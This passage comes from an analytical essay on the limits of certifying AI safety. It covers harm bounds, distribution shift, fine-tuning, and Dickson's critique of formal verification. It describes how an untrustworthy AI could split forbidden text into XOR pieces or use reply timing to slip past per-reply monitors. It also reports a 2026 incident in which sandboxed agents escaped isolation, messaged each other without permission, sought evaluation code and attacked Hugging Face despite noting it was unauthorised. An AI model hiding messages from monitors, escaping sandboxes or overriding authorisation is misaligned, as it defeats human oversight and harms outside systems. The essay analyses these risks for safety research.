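The other two values are not pessimistic. With a distance of 0.01, the best possible guesser who saw a prompt drawn from P or Q with equal chance could name the source only 50.5% of the time. Few test sets are likely to resemble real traffic that closely. Testers also can't measure the distance by comparing lists of prompts, because two samples of long prompts would have almost none in common even if they came from the same distribution. For the second term, the 3/n rule implies that reviewers who can recognise harm would have to read about 30,000 unflagged replies without finding a harmful one to show that the rate is below 10⁻⁴.

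The true harm rate may be far below the bound, because unfamiliar prompts can be harmless. Suppose 99% of real prompts follow P and the other 1% concern a new product. If testers sample the new prompts separately and show that at most one in 1,000 leads to harm, the third term falls from 0.01 to 0.00001. Finding out what has changed can therefore lower the bound much more than tightening the certificate.

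A worst-case bound holds for every input in its domain, so it doesn't need the distance. The third term becomes the share of real prompts that fall outside the domain. This is an advantage against an attacker who keeps sending one prompt that works, because the distance from almost any test distribution to the attacker's prompts is then close to 1.

### Harm that depends on who asks

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how tracking apps hide on a phone. A woman who thinks her partner is tracking her needs the answer, but the partner could use it to hide the app better. A classifier that reads only the text has to treat both requests alike. Blocking the answer denies the woman the help she needs, while the partner's use of it adds to the second term if the classifier allows it.

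The people who ask can also change while the prompts stay the same. Suppose one in 10,000 people who ask this question is a stalker. Then a forum recommends the chatbot, and the share rises to one in 100. The distance between the old and new prompts could be zero, yet the harm from answering this question would rise a hundredfold. The bound holds only if the distance covers everything that harm depends on, including the asker's purpose, which developers can rarely observe.

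### Harmless answers that combine

A fraudster asks a model for a notice in the style of a company's finance department, then for a list of the company's senior staff, then for a web page with a login form. These are ordinary office requests, and a certificate about single replies could be true of all three replies even though together they make a phishing kit. To rule out this harm, the certificate would have to cover the whole set of replies, but the fraudster can spread the requests over several accounts or several companies' models.

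In some cases no classifier that reads one reply at a time could succeed, however good it was. Let m be a forbidden text written in bits, and r a random string of the same length. An untrustworthy AI could put r in one reply and m XOR r in another. Each string on its own is indistinguishable from coin flips and carries no information about m. Anyone who has both can recover the text:

$$r\oplus(m\oplus r)=m$$

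A filter could block everything that looks random, but an AI might hide the two pieces in its choice of ordinary words.

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) proposes a defence for problems that have exactly one correct solution. The AI must prove that its solution is correct and that no other exists. Its only remaining choice is whether to answer, which conveys at most one bit. A reader of the post pointed out that an AI could still send information through the timing of its reply. The defence also doesn't cover most requests to a language model, because they have many acceptable answers.

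### Tools and long tasks

An agent is reorganising a company's files. It deletes some old backups, which is harmless because the originals still exist. Later it converts the originals to a new format and overwrites them, which would be harmless if the backups still existed. A classifier that judges each command separately approves both, and the company loses its data.

Long tasks also add up small risks. If each step fails with probability at most p, whatever happened before it, then a task of T steps fails with probability at most

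$$T\,p$$

If each step has at most a one in a million chance of failure, whatever happened before it, a task of 10,000 steps could fail up to 1% of the time. It is hard to show that the limit holds whatever happened before. Tests on randomly drawn starting prompts don't show this, because the agent's actions determine what it sees later. One odd choice at step 20 can take it to a website unlike anything in the tests, where it may fail much more often.

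### Training after certification

Suppose a company buys a certified model and fine-tunes it (trains it further) on its own customer-service records. The certificate was for the original weights. A hash like those in Andric's evidence files would show that the weights had changed, but not whether the model still had the certified property.

Training can change a model's behaviour considerably. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning run that contributed to an internal research model. As the run went on, agents more often searched for hidden files and evaluation code and communicated with each other without permission. This was large-scale training by a developer, so the effect may differ in size when a customer fine-tunes a model. Still, a certificate based on an early version of that model would have been inaccurate for the later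 one.

For small changes, a proof can include a margin. Suppose that fine-tuning adds a matrix ΔW to the model's final matrix and leaves everything else alone. If h is the vector that enters this matrix, no token's score can move by more than ‖ΔW‖‖h‖, so the preferred token stays the same as long as its lead m satisfies

$$m>2\,\lVert\Delta W\rVert\,\lVert h\rVert$$

With ‖ΔW‖ = 0.01 and ‖h‖ = 100, any lead above 2 is safe. Changes to earlier layers are harder to bound because later layers can magnify them. Compact proofs are another option because their program gives a valid bound for any weights. A developer could rerun it after fine-tuning, though the bound might be useless if training had changed how the network worked.

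### The Hugging Face incident

A guarantee about an agent usually also depends on the agent's surroundings. It has the form "if A, then G", where A might be "the agent cannot reach the internet" and G "the agent cannot attack outside systems". If A is false, the guarantee is still true as a conditional statement but gives no reason to believe G.

In July 2026 an assumption of this kind failed at OpenAI. The company was testing the hacking skills of AI agents in sandboxes, virtual computers that were supposed to keep the agents apart from each other and, in these tests, off the internet. But the agents could all install software through a shared internal package server, which had its own internet connection. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages through this server and that about 700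 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Nobody had issued a certificate for these agents, so the incident did not test one, but it shows how ordinary infrastructure can make an assumption about isolation false.

OpenAI had warnings before the breach. According to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), an agent left a note for other agents on the server on 12 May, and by 26 May agents had used the server to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this at about that time. Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert about the agents' activity on 27 June, but on-call staff decided the test could continue. The server failed in early July. Staff closed the routes they had found and resumed testing on 7 July, and the next day agents set up a new message board. The leaders who handled the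 July outage did not yet understand what the messages meant. A written list of the assumptions behind the tests might have helped responders recognize which discoveries should stop the work.

Losing isolation also ruins calculations that treat agents as independent. As an invented example, give each of 1,200 agents a one in 1,000 chance of finding a way out. If they are isolated, about 1.2 of them escape on average. If they share what they find, the chance that at least one succeeds is

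$$1-0.999^{1200}\approx 70\%$$

and then all of them can follow, so the average rises to about 840. In the real incident, METR found that the agents reached milestones together that none could have reached alone.

### Dickson's critique and the replies

OpenAI misjudged a server that it owned. A guarantee about harm in the wider world is harder to give, because it needs assumptions about biology, machines and people. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that such guarantees are out of reach for the AI threats people worry about most.

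His first objection is that proofs are about symbols rather than the world. Engineers used formal methods to check the computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars. They could guarantee the absence of certain programming errors, but not that every transistor would work or that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

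Dickson also thinks that the important harms are too complicated to model. His example is a DNA synthesis machine with a proof that its products are harmless. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes the same objection in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, where he says the proposal would require about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dickson thinks the harms from chatbots seem even harder to model. A reply could end up in a speech or a stranger's inbox, so a developer trying to rule out misinformation would not know whose minds to model. Even a genuine photograph can mislead people when someone presents it out of context.

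Finally, Dickson asks how a buyer would know that the machine in front of them is the one in the proof.

The defenders first reply that he has set the standard too high. Agustín Martínez Suñé points out that a specification can include probabilities of harm, so the approach doesn't require a failure rate of zero. Ammann adds that a world model can be accurate without being exact. A model that implies only that a temperature will stay below 50 may be enough to prove that a machine won't overheat, without anyone knowing the precise starting conditions. For DNA, she suggests checking whether any protein that a virus makes could help it enter a human cell. If none could, the virus could not infect anyone, and nobody would need to simulate a whole body.

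This rule is a good answer to the demand for a full simulation, but Ammann acknowledges that it would also block some useful gene therapies. It also covers only one route to harm, and a conservative model is safe only if its list of routes is complete. Dickson mentions that someone could use gene-editing tools to insert a sequence directly into human cells, so the sequence would not need to get in by itself.

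Another reply is to specify physical limits instead of harm. In a comment on Ammann's post, Omohundro explains that he and Tegmark never meant to prove which DNA sequences are safe. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the DNA synthesizer cannot make any others. This is much easier to certify, but it leaves the board to judge which sequences are safe.

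Ammann describes a design with two controllers for systems such as power grids. An advanced AI runs the system, and a simple backup takes over whenever the AI is about to enter a state from which the backup could not restore safety. The verifier then only has to check a couple of steps ahead. This design suits a grid, where operators can often reverse a bad setting. It would do little for a chatbot, because no backup can take back a reply that someone has already read.

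Ammann concedes most of Dickson's point about chatbots. She does not consider guaranteed safe AI promising for them, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally. She recommends it for grids, supply chains and other fields that scientists understand well. She also observes that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that in this one they are at least explicit, so others can inspect them. A monitor can compare the world model's predictions with actual events and switch the system to a cautious fallback when they differ. For Dickson's buyer, cryptographic authentication could tie a proof to a particular system, though the hardware would still have to be free of tampering.

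Hatfield-Dodds was not persuaded, and replied that advocates discuss well-understood, closed domains when arguing that guarantees are feasible, but cite the dangers of general AI when arguing that they are important. This criticism is fair to the movement as a whole, but less fair to Ammann, who openly states the limits of the approach. The defenders have a strong case for guarantees in narrow physical systems. But the two sides mostly agree that no such guarantee is available for a language model that gives advice to the public.

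### What happened with verified software

Programmers have proved properties of real software for decades, so there is evidence about where verified systems fail. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) found 16 bugs in three systems that keep copies of data consistent across several servers. Each system had a machine-checked proof and between 20,000 and 54,000 lines of code.

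| Where the bug was | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verified protocol | 0 | |
| Code that connects the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A server expected each client request to arrive in one piece and crashed when one did not. |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool could accept incorrect programs. |
| Specification | 2 | It did not require each request to take effect exactly once. |

The zero in the first row is impressive because the researchers spent more than eight months on the study and looked specifically for bugs in the protocols, which are hard to get right. Mature systems without proofs had many such bugs. The proofs removed the class of error they covered, and the failures arose where verified code interacted with something unverified. Three research prototypes are a small sample, though, and the researchers may have missed some bugs.

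Newer projects state these limits more openly. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) proves that its code computes the right results and never halts with an error. It does not rule out leaks through running time, so an attacker who times the program might learn a key even if the program meets its full specification.

Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, had AI agents build verified programs that check the answers of automated solvers. This work revealed soundness defects in three existing proof checkers and five solvers. One solver produced valid proofs about a different problem from the one it was given. In a deliberate test, an early version of Philipp's own checker passed verification with two of its exit commands swapped, and it printed "verified" every time it rejected a proof. Philipp fixed this by extending the proof to the step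 that prints the verdict. Each of the project's products now comes with a list of what users still have to trust. The list includes the specifications, because people can review and test them but cannot prove that they capture what was intended.

Language models would probably have the same problem, but worse. Fonseca and colleagues found their 16 bugs in components that typically had only a few hundred lines of code, and built a testing tool that detects 13 of them. When a model talks to the public, the unverified part includes the users, and nobody can test users as thoroughly as a few hundred lines of code. The database researchers also had a precise definition of consistency to prove, while anyone certifying that a model is harmless would first have to find a precise definition of harm.

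### Properties defined by internal concepts

Mechanistic understanding might supply a property that is closer to harm than a classifier's verdict on the text. Dalrymple and colleagues' suggestion that a chatbot should never give advice it believes to be harmful is an example. Ammann's version of guaranteed safety would not use it, because she largely agrees with Hatfield-Dodds that the weights of large models are intractable to reason about. For researchers who are more hopeful, let G be the event that an internal feature for "this will hurt someone" is active. The bound keeps the same form:

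$$Q(H)\;\le\;P(G)+P(H\text{ and not }G)+\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

The middle term is small only if harm rarely happens without the feature, which is a new assumption. It requires the feature to track the concept its label names, which is already hard to establish. It also requires the model to represent the harm. If a model recommends the wrong drug dose by mistake, or answers a stalker who gives no hint of his purpose, there is no representation of the harm to detect.

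A certificate could cover the classifier and the feature together. Suppose the model recognises the harm in half of the cases the classifier misses, and the feature is active in 90% of those. The second term of the bound then falls from 10⁻⁴ to 5.5 × 10⁻⁵. This is a worthwhile gain, but if the certificate also limits P(G) to 10⁻⁶, the total bound only drops from 0.010101 to 0.010057, because most of the bound still comes from the distance between certified and real prompts.

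Internal evidence could reduce that third term in a different way. Ladner and Althoff prove their results for boxes of activations, and it takes little computation to check whether a new prompt's activations fall inside a box. A developer could have the system refuse any prompt whose activations fall outside every box. The certificate would then cover every prompt the system answered. But each of today's boxes is built around the rewordings of a single sentence, so the system would refuse almost everything.

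The Hugging Face incident gives some reason to think that a model's own concepts can help when an assumption about its surroundings fails. Studying the weights could not have revealed that the package server was connected to the internet. But the agents' written reasoning shows that some of them recognised the attack as outside their task and possibly unauthorised, and METR reports that they joined in anyway. A rule against continuing while the model represents an action as unauthorised might have stopped those agents, though perhaps not all of them. OpenAI describes another agent, in training, that considered whether copying a hidden program was allowed, decided that it only had to solve the task, and went ahead. If a model can dismiss a concern in its reasoning, the feature for "unauthorised" may be inactive by the time it acts.
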